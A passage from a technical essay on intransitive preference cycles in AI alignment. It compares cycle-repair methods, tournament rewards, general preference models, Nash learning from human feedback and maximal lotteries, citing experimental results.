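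Larger groups of answers give more evidence about which comparisons are wrong. In simulations by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 76% of the dropped comparisons were errors when groups had eight answers, and 92% were errors when groups had twelve. With four answers and a judge that is right 90% of the time, only about 54% of the dropped comparisons are errors, even if the method always drops as few as possible. More than half of the cycles in such groups involve three answers, while the fourth beats or loses to all of them and so gives no reason to drop one comparison in the cycle over another. The developer could ask the judge about each pair in the cycle several more times and drop the comparison with the smallest majority, which would at least give a reason for the choice.

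The essay also suggests keeping only the score part of a Hodge decomposition. This avoids the arbitrary choice because the three scores in a balanced cycle are equal. But it can blur distinctions that the data support. In the five-answer example, it leaves B and C tied, although B beat C and dropping a single comparison would give a consistent ranking with B ahead.

### Tournament rewards

Comparing every pair is a lot of work, since eight answers form 28 pairs, so several developers have tried knockout tournaments instead. The results of a knockout tournament cannot contain a cycle, because each answer drops out after its first loss. Any cycle in the underlying preferences remains, but the tournament omits the comparison that would reveal it.

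Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat a fourth answer, D. There are three possible brackets.

| D's first opponent | Other first-round match | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| C | A beats B | C beats A | C |

Whichever answer meets D first wins the tournament. The judge's opinions are the same in every row, so the bracket alone determines the winner. A Condorcet winner, however, would win from any position in the bracket as long as the judge makes no mistakes.

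Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ArenaRL* that random brackets can eliminate good answers too early, so they seed the bracket. In their experiments, an AI agent makes eight attempts at a task such as planning a trip. One attempt, the anchor, always uses the model's most likely next word, and the other seven include some randomness. A judge scores each of the seven against the anchor, and these scores determine the seeds. The strongest seed then meets the weakest, and an attempt's reward depends mainly on how far it advances.

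The seeded tournament takes 14 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. On a travel-planning benchmark, the agent trained this way beat a set of reference solutions 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% when the judge compared every pair during training. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings also took 14 comparisons but reached only 30.2%. Using the seeded tournament instead of comparing every pair therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly on average.

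It still doesn't give a good reason to favour one answer in a cycle. If D is the anchor in the example above, the answer with the highest score against D becomes the top seed, meets D first and wins. The order of A, B and C then depends on how each compares with a poor answer rather than on how they compare with one another.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tournament with newly shuffled brackets and adds up each answer's wins. In the example, A, B and C would each average one win per tournament, so their totals would be nearly equal after enough repeats. But with three tournaments, there is only a 22% chance that each meets D first exactly once, so luck still has a large effect on the totals.

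The experiment compared different numbers of tournaments when training a model to write research reports, with eight reports per prompt. The table gives benchmark scores after one and two passes through the training data, for tournaments that compared reports in pairs.

| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 |
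| 2 tournaments | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 tournaments | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Most of the tournament rewards did better than the win rate, and using up to three tournaments also took fewer comparisons. But three tournaments gave the best score after one pass and the worst after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but each score comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be chance. The researchers also didn't measure cycles, so the results can't show whether cycles are the reason averaging over brackets helps.

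### Which comparison was the mistake?

All these methods assume that a cycle contains an error. The cycle in the blue sky panel doesn't, and any ranking of the three answers overrules a 2/3 majority. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes a dataset of cycles in which each comparison is correct for the quality it compares. The researchers took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and chose sets of three in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. A repair method would have to discard one of these comparisons. The researchers built these cycles deliberately, so the dataset doesn't show how often annotators switch between qualities in this way.

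Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest three ways to protect real cycles from removal, which they leave for future work. A developer could give more weight to comparisons the judge is confident about, ask several judges, or check whether the same kind of cycle recurs across prompts. All three would help distinguish stable cycles from random ones, but a stable cycle could still be a mistake, caused for example by a bias that affects the judge in the same way every time.

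Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine what a person wants. They describe her behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce that same behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

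For an annotator who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the possible explanations include these:

- She prefers A to B to C, and a bias makes her pick C over A.
- She prefers B to C to A, and a bias makes her pick A over B.
- She makes no mistakes, and what she wants depends on which two answers she sees.
- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces these picks regardless.

Asking her a hundred more times would not help if she gives the same answers each time, because each explanation predicts exactly that.

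Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which a person is perfectly rational and wants exactly whatever she does. A realistic account of human biases requires a much longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces an explanation in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes, and this explanation is about as simple as the original.

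They do not consider the task hopeless, but they argue that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. A developer who repairs cycles makes two such assumptions: that a true ranking exists, and that the explanation with the fewest errors is best. Even averaging over repeated answers assumes that errors are independent and less common than correct answers.

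These assumptions are more reasonable for some tasks than for others. If a judge compares answers to a maths problem, the developer can use the correct answer to check whether the dropped comparisons were wrong. The essay on inconsistent preferences gives a harder example, in which an AI assistant notices that a gambling addict's cyclic preference makes him lose money at the casino. The assistant might treat the gambling as the mistake because he otherwise cares about money, but his behaviour alone would fit equally well if he wanted to gamble and was mistaken about money elsewhere.

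In the blue sky example, a developer could show the annotator her three picks and ask whether she wants to change one. If she says she overlooked C's error when she picked C over A, dropping that comparison is a correction. If she stands by all three picks, dropping one would misrepresent her preferences. Trusting her account is also a normative assumption, but it is easier to defend than using a tie-breaking rule to choose which comparison to drop.

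## Can a reward model represent cycles directly?

A reward model scores one output at a time, so it cannot represent a cycle. A general preference model takes two outputs and predicts which one wins, so it can predict that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability above 1/2. The developer can then train on the comparisons without choosing which ones to drop.

### Reading both outputs together

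The simplest design puts the prompt and both answers into one text and trains a language model to predict the winner. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that the loss is smallest when the prediction for every pair equals the true preference probability. For the blue sky panel, that probability is 2/3 at each step of the cycle.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation for large groups, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. With 64 answers, a pairwise model has to process 2,016 pairs, whereas a reward model processes each answer once.

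The predictions can also contradict each other when the order changes. For example, the model might give A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first, but give B a 60% chance when B comes first. Developers usually shuffle the order during training, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Averaging the predictions from both orders eliminates the contradiction, giving A a 55% chance here, but requires running the model twice for each pair.

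To measure position bias in models that compare images, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) swaps the images in each pair and checks whether accuracy changes. This check can miss the bias. If the better image comes first in half of the pairs, a model that always picks the first image is right 50% of the time in both orders.

### Preferences as angles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems. Their General Preference Model (GPM) reads each answer separately, as a reward model does, but gives it a short list of numbers (a vector) instead of one number. In the smallest version, each answer gets two numbers. The score of an answer (a, b) over an answer (c, d) is

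ad − bc,

and the logistic function σ turns this score into a probability. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two orders always agree. The language model reads each answer once, and the rest is simple arithmetic.

GPM scales every vector to length 1, so each answer is an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge. The score is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second, measured anticlockwise. The blue sky cycle needs three arrows 120° apart.

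| Answer | Angle | Vector | Beats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 |

A score of 0.87 gives a probability of about 0.70. To match the panel's 2/3, the model would multiply every score by 0.8. GPM learns such a multiplier for each prompt.

The same circle can also represent a ranking. With A at 0°, B at 40° and C at 80°, A beats B and C, and B beats C. Any set of arrows that fits inside half a circle forms a ranking, but the circle represents long rankings poorly. If five answers are spread evenly from 0° to 170°, each beats the next with a score of 0.68, while the best beats the worst with a score of only 0.17.

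Larger versions of GPM give each answer several pairs of numbers. Each pair is an arrow in its own plane, and the model adds up the scores from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that n answers with 2n numbers each can reproduce any pattern of pairwise scores. Their experiments used between two and eight numbers per answer, far too few to guarantee this for everything a chatbot might write. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which each answer has the vector (r, 1), where r is its reward, because the score is then the difference between the two rewards.

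### Tests on built cycles and ordinary pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles like those described earlier. They built the cycles by switching the quality being compared from pair to pair, using ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset, such as these for three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi.

| Answer | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
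| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. Adding up the ratings would not produce a cycle, because A and C would tie at 12 and B would have 10.

The four datasets have between 216 and 363 items each. GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. No set of rewards can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the reward model could score at most about 67%, although Zhang and colleagues compare it to random guessing. The test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, and training made 50 passes through the data. The result shows that GPM can store cycles, but it is weak evidence that GPM can predict them for new prompts.

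On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, GPM's gains depend heavily on who trained the baseline. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a second comparison with the same two base models. The table gives average accuracy, using the best version of GPM in each case.

| Base model | Comparison | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 |
| Gemma 2B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.76 | 80.99 |
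| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.46 | 91.14 |

With Gemma, GPM's lead shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2, mostly because the second Bradley–Terry model was much better than the first. The remaining lead is small, and neither paper reports how much scores vary between training runs.

### Training a policy on pair scores

Zhang and colleagues also propose a training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and GPM calculates each answer's average score against the others. The developer then trains the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and repeats the process with the new policy. Identity preference optimization uses win rates similarly, but win rates cannot exceed 1, whereas GPO's scores are log odds and have no fixed limit.

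Like that method, GPO gives each answer one number per round, so a balanced cycle still has no effect when its answers are all produced equally often by the policy.

After three rounds, the policies trained with GPM won more often on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, but they also produced longer answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model that supplied the scores | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (tokens) |
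|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.20 | 42.21 | 2,151 |
| GPM, 2B | 48.25 | 37.74 | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.56 | 40.37 | 1,969 |
| GPM, 8B | 41.54 | 38.98 | 3,249 |

Correcting for length reverses the result at both model sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising comprehensive answers, which tend to be longer. When they adjusted the training method for length, the length-controlled win rates were almost equal, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

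### Adding a scalar reward

Suppose the panel's preferences among the three blue sky answers, A, B and C, form a cycle, but everyone prefers a fourth answer, D, to all of them. A version of GPM with one plane cannot represent this, because D beats only the arrows in the half circle anticlockwise from it, and three arrows that form a cycle never fit into one half circle. Two planes are enough, because A, B and C can form their cycle in one plane and all point in the same direction in the other, where D beats them.

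*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that, however many planes GPM has, there is some cycle it can't represent alongside a dominant answer like D. The proof uses a cycle whose arrows are the same in every plane and shows that D must lose to at least one member of the cycle. But GPM could produce the same scores with the whole cycle in one plane, which would leave the other planes free for D, so this example doesn't prove the claim.

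A different example does support it. Suppose six answers form two separate three-way cycles, with ties between the two groups. Reproducing these scores exactly with four numbers per answer requires both planes, and the three vectors in each cycle add up to zero. D's scores against the three members of either cycle therefore also add up to zero, so D cannot beat all three.

The paper's solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score:

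score of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A over B.

The cyclic score has a fixed maximum, so a high enough reward puts D above every answer in the cycle. HRC is a restricted form of GPM, with two extra numbers per answer, r and a constant. It therefore can't represent anything a larger GPM couldn't, but it may learn rankings more easily. In a test with constructed cycles and a dominant fourth answer, both models learned the dominant answer first, then the cycle. HRC learned the dominant answer faster and was more accurate at the end.

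On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers, HRC also came first, but by a small margin.

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, one plane | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, two planes | 57.12 | 70.67 |

GPM, which can represent cycles, did no better than Bradley–Terry in three of its four tests. The paper highlights HRC's results on prompts with several equally good answers, where the Llama version beat Bradley–Terry by one prompt, scoring 76 of 102 (74.51%) against 75 (73.53%).

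HRC also doesn't fully separate rankings from cycles. Its cyclic part is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). An answer's average cyclic score could therefore range from −0.53 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the cyclic part could include a good deal of ordinary ranking information. Okahara and colleagues make a similar split in their statistical model, but they add constraints and prove that these give each part a unique value.

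The researchers then used HRC to train a policy for three rounds, shifting weight from the reward to the cyclic part each round. In round t, the reward had a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part had a weight of 1 − 1/√t.

| Round | Weight of the reward | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

With the Llama version of HRC, this schedule gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.90%. Equal weights gave 40.62%, and swapping the two columns gave 38.66%. The researchers conclude that a policy should learn general quality first and finer distinctions later. But the results would look much the same if the cyclic part didn't help, since the policy did best when that part had the least weight. A run without the cyclic part could distinguish these explanations, but the closest comparison is a separately trained Bradley–Terry model, which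 scored 40.56%, almost the same as HRC with equal weights. With the Gemma versions, HRC had a clearer advantage, scoring 43.00% with equal weights compared with 40.08% for Bradley–Terry.

### Training on several dimensions at once

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use GPM mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without writing better answers. They treat each of GPM's planes as a separate dimension of quality. Each training step works as follows:

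1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. In each of three planes, GPM calculates every answer's average score against the other seven.
3. The program rescales the eight averages in each plane to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. It adds up each answer's three results, and GRPO makes the answers with high totals more likely.

The rescaling stops one plane from dominating just because its numbers are larger. Suppose one plane mostly tracks length. A padded answer might gain 1.5 there but lose 1 in each of the other two planes, for a total of −0.5. Umer and colleagues prove that a policy which improves on one dimension gets a lower total if its losses on the others outweigh the gain. But this follows from adding up the dimensions, and would be just as true of three ordinary rewards.

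A policy could still learn to exploit one plane, so the researchers monitor each plane's share of the variation among answers. They measure drift as the KL divergence between the current shares and the starting shares. Suppose each of the three planes starts with a third of the variation, and later one has 70% and the others 15% each. The drift is then 0.28, above their threshold of 0.2, so the controller cuts the dominant plane's weight from 1 to about 0.56 and raises the other two to about 1.22. It also increases the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

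With an 8B GPM, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward. Its answers were shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens instead of 1,893. The policy also scored higher on three other benchmarks.

The improvement is large, but cycles don't seem to explain it, because a single plane can already represent a cycle and the version with one plane did only slightly better than Bradley–Terry.

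| Reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 41.92 |
| GPM, 1 plane | 44.21 |
| GPM, 2 planes | 51.86 |
| GPM, 3 planes | 56.51 |
| GPM, 4 planes | 56.18 |
| GPM, 6 planes | 55.74 |

Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the result to 52.34%. The method also averages each answer's scores before it updates the policy, so the members of a balanced cycle all get zero, just as equally good answers would. Umer and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to train three ordinary reward models, for example for accuracy, helpfulness and style, and to rescale and add their scores in the same way.

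The evidence for the drift controller is mixed. After five passes through the training data, the policy scored 56.47% with the controller and 47.82% without it. The run with the controller was also 3.67 points ahead after three passes, but drift in the other run was then only 0.11. Unless drift had briefly exceeded 0.2 earlier, the controller would not yet have acted. After two passes, the run without the controller was ahead by about 2 points. Differences of this size may therefore be partly chance.

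### Cycles or extra flexibility?

RewardBench gives a model two answers per prompt, which is too few for a cycle. RewardBench 2 gives it four but never compares the three rejected answers with one another. A reward model that cannot represent cycles could therefore score 100% on both, so a model that can represent them has no built-in advantage. The only known cycles in these studies are those that researchers built by switching criteria.

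Even on data with natural cycles, the possible gain from representing them is small. Leading LLM judges produce a cycle on only 5% to 9% of prompts with four answers, and the best ranking of those answers then contradicts only one of the six comparisons. Cycles would therefore make the best possible ranking wrong on only 0.8% to 1.5% of all comparisons. A model that represents cycles could get these comparisons right only if the cycles were predictable, and many of them are probably random errors.

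Model size doesn't explain the gains either. All three papers compared GPM with Bradley–Terry models built on the same base models, and the extra numbers per answer add very few parameters. But GPM and HRC differ from a standard reward model in other ways, such as the learned multiplier for each prompt. Removing this multiplier from the Gemma version of HRC with one plane lowered its RewardBench 2 score from 57.63 to 56.49, erasing about two thirds of its lead over Bradley–Terry. With Llama and two planes, removing it raised the score from 70.67 to 71.04, so these small differences are hard to interpret.

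A more flexible model can also predict preferences better when they contain no cycles, because Bradley–Terry rewards cannot fit many transitive preferences, such as those of a judge who finds similar answers easier to compare.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing GPM with a model that multiplies the difference between two rewards by a positive number that depends on the pair. This model could learn that some pairs are easier to compare than others, but it could never produce a cycle, because it would always predict that the answer with the higher reward is preferred. They could train both models on the same data, then test them on new prompts for which repeated judgements had confirmed which triples are cyclic. If GPM did better only on the cyclic triples, its ability to represent cycles would be the likely reason. If it did no better on either kind of triple, a transitive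 model would be enough.

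## What should a system do when no output is best?

If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, then whichever output a system always gives, a majority would prefer some other output. One proposal is to choose among several outputs at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Other proposals let one output respond to another, or replace the single reward with several.

### Maximal lotteries

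A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over outputs that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

Suppose an LLM judge compares the three blue sky answers many times. It picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. These shares add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. The margins are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C, and 0.6 for C over A.

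Under the maximal lottery, the system outputs A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. We can check this by calculating the lottery's average margin against each answer.

| Answer in the mix | Probability | Margin against A | Margin against B | Margin against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | 1/2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
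| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mix ties with each answer. Any other mix is a weighted average of A, B and C, so it also ties.

In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because C beats A by the largest margin, and only B beats C. With equal sampling, a reward model would give B and C the same top reward, since each has an average win rate of 55%, and would rank A last at 40%. The lottery still picks A twice as often as C, because only A beats B.

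Every set of preferences over finitely many outputs has at least one maximal lottery, by a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Adding an exact copy of one output does not change the probabilities of the others. If the dataset contained two copies of B, they would share B's probability of 1/2, and A and C would keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the result. If A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, for example, a slightly reworded B might narrowly beat A.

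### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. They use a general preference model to set up a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal is to find the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

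max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. An opponent can always get 50% by copying π, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%, and the solution guarantees exactly that. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the solution is the maximal lottery if a tie counts as half a win.

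As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

so each player pays for its own drift. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty leaves some probability on other answers even when one answer is clearly preferred. Suppose the policy starts out writing A and B equally often, and people prefer A 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the solution is to write A every time. With τ = 0.1, it is to write A 73% of the time.

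A developer needs to train only one policy. The game is symmetric, so two copies that start out identical and follow the same update rule will stay identical. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this to justify self-play, in which a policy plays against itself. The training rounds are like those of General Preference Optimization, except that each answer's reward is its share of wins against the policy's other answers.

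### Why self-play can go in circles

Plain self-play may never converge, just as repeated rounds of IPO can keep changing the favoured answer. In the blue sky panel, where every majority is 2/3, the equilibrium policy writes each answer a third of the time. Suppose each round trains the policy fully against the previous round's policy, with a small penalty (τ = 0.05) for drifting from equal thirds. If the policy starts by writing A slightly more than a third of the time, the imbalance grows.

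| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 14% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| 4 | 87% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| 7 | 93% | 7% | 0% |

The average over rounds 5 to 7 is almost exactly a third for each output. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee is for more gradual updates, but it also applies to the average of all the policies in training rather than the last one. Using that average with a language model would require storing many past versions of the model.

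A stronger penalty dampens the swings. With τ = 0.2, the same policy gets close to equal thirds within a few rounds. A theorem in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) implies that the process in this example converges from any starting point if τ is above 1/6.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead has the policy play against a blend of itself and the starting policy. They prove that after T rounds, the KL divergence between the last policy and the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds, though convergence may be much faster in practice. The proof assumes that the developer can set the probability of every answer separately, which a neural network doesn't allow.

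### Tests with robots and language models

Swamy and colleagues ran an early experiment with preferences that were cyclic by design. They combined the preferences of three groups in varying proportions, with each group ranking the same three options transitively. Self-play learned almost exactly the right mix of options. Training with a reward model typically produced a policy that always chose a single option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model throughout.

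They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on a plane divided into slices like a pizza. Each position lost to positions in the next slice, and within a slice, positions further from the centre were better. By symmetry, the ideal policy spreads its final positions evenly over the slices. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles around the plane, so it covered the slices evenly on average but not at any one moment.

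Self-play did less well when the researchers reversed some comparisons at random, matching the reward model on some tasks and doing noticeably worse on others. They suggest that a reward model helps by averaging out errors, an advantage that matters if many of the cycles in AI feedback are random.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on a language model that summarises text. They varied the opponent and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare the results with an ordinary RLHF policy.

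| Weight of the starting policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting policy only) | 14.8% |

Mixing a little of the starting policy into the opponent seems to help, and mixing in a lot clearly hurts. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models and neither was carefully tuned. Three of the trained policies form a cycle, in which the one with weight 0.5 beats RLHF, RLHF beats plain self-play, and plain self-play beats the one with weight 0.5. The largest of these majorities is only 51.1%, so the cycle is probably due to chance.

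*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) later compared Nash-MD with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method. A model with half a billion parameters trained with Nash-MD won 60.7% of the time against one trained with RLOO. The preference model that supplied the training signal also judged the comparison, which may have favoured Nash-MD. Neither experiment with language models measured how much of the gain came from prompts with cyclic preferences.

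### What the equilibrium guarantees

The theoretical case for Nash learning is stronger. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty for drift, the equilibrium is a single output if and only if that output is a Condorcet winner. If another output beat it, an opponent could choose that output and win more than half the time. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three outputs. It can't mix two, because whichever one beats the other would also beat the mix.

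In the earlier example with majorities of 55%, 55% and 90%, Nash learning picks the Condorcet winner, A, while a standard reward model scores B highest. If three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, Nash learning produces only the fourth.

Liu and colleagues present the mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If the same 51% of people prefer A to every other answer, the equilibrium is to write A every time, and the other 49% get nothing they prefer. Only the penalty for drift or another method could protect them.

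These results do not require very accurate win probabilities. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the win probability in the game's payoff with a function Ψ of that probability. They prove that the game always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. A preference model can therefore misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly identifies which side has the majority.

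They also study the Smith set, the smallest group of outputs in which every member beats every output outside the group. If the three blue sky answers all beat a fourth, the Smith set is those three. For continuous payoffs, the game never selects anything outside this set if and only if Ψ also satisfies

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2),

which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Several natural payoffs meet this condition, but they lead to different mixes. For the LLM judge with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the mixes are:

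| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Log odds of winning | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| 1 for a majority win, −1 for a loss | 33% | 33% | 33% |

So the choice of which answers to include is robust, but their probabilities depend on a decision by the developer.

### The welfare guarantee

A majority can prefer an output that is worse for people on average, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study average utility instead. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Each user values each output between 0 and 1 and chooses between two outputs with the Bradley–Terry model:

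P(x ≻ y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))).

The larger β is, the more reliably users choose what they value more. With β = 5, a user picks the better of two outputs more than 99% of the time when their values differ by 1, but only 73% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. For β = 5, the exact lower bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. Nash learning matches the lower bound as β grows. Without a penalty for drift from the starting policy, RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, twice the lower bound. With a penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and has no limit if the sampling method pairs some outputs with each other more often than others. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any starting policy and any limit on drift, relative to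 the best policy within that limit.

The guarantee depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less about the difference between two options. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 35% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, and 10% rank C ≻ B ≻ A. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their third at 0, A has an average utility of 0.55 and B has 0.935. If people always pick the option they prefer, A beats B by 55% to 45%, and Nash learning chooses A. If they choose as Gölz and colleagues assume, with β = 5, people who rank A first pick it over B only 62% of the time, because they like both almost equally. B then beats A with about 65% of the vote, and Nash learning chooses B.

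Annotators with strong habits or clear instructions may not behave like this. If they all follow a rule that is easy to apply reliably, such as "pick the shorter answer", they could agree almost unanimously even when users value the two answers almost equally. Distortion also describes only the worst case, so a method with a worse guarantee may do better on ordinary prompts.

### Should a system answer at random?

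A user normally sees only one answer, and in the blue sky panel, whichever answer the lottery draws, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. On average, a third of people get their favourite answer whether the system always writes A or mixes all three equally. But if it always writes A, the people who want a quick answer get their favourite every time and the other two groups never do, while with the lottery each group gets its favourite a third of the time.

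That argument works best for a system that answers the same kind of question many times, and is weaker for a single important decision. Pásztor and colleagues also object that randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Two patients who ask the same question about a medicine should not get different advice because of a random draw.

Defenders of lotteries can reply that a system without randomness still makes arbitrary choices. Swamy and colleagues point out that noise in the training data may determine how a reward model breaks a cycle. A developer can also rule out unsafe answers before training, or make one random draw for each question and give everyone the resulting answer. However, a majority margin reflects how many people prefer one answer to another, not how harmful the answers are. If one answer in a cycle is far more dangerous than the others and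 the developer has not excluded it, the system will still give that answer some of the time.

Other critics might want more randomness, so that if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the system writes A 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues study a general version of this goal, called preference matching, in which the policy must reproduce a target distribution that reflects the diversity of preferences. They prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target, even if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

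The result concerns games without a penalty for drift. Ordinary RLHF can match the 60/40 split in this simple case if the answers start out equally likely and τ is 1, because the odds of A over B then become e^(log 1.5) = 1.5. But matching may not be desirable. If users arrive at random, it gives them the answer they prefer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while always writing A does so 60% of the time.

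### Letting one output answer another

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the lottery by using a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. One policy, the leader, writes an answer. Another policy, the follower, sees that answer and tries to write one that people prefer. The leader's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the follower's. Without a penalty for drift, the leader never needs to randomise and can write the answer whose worst defeat is the narrowest.

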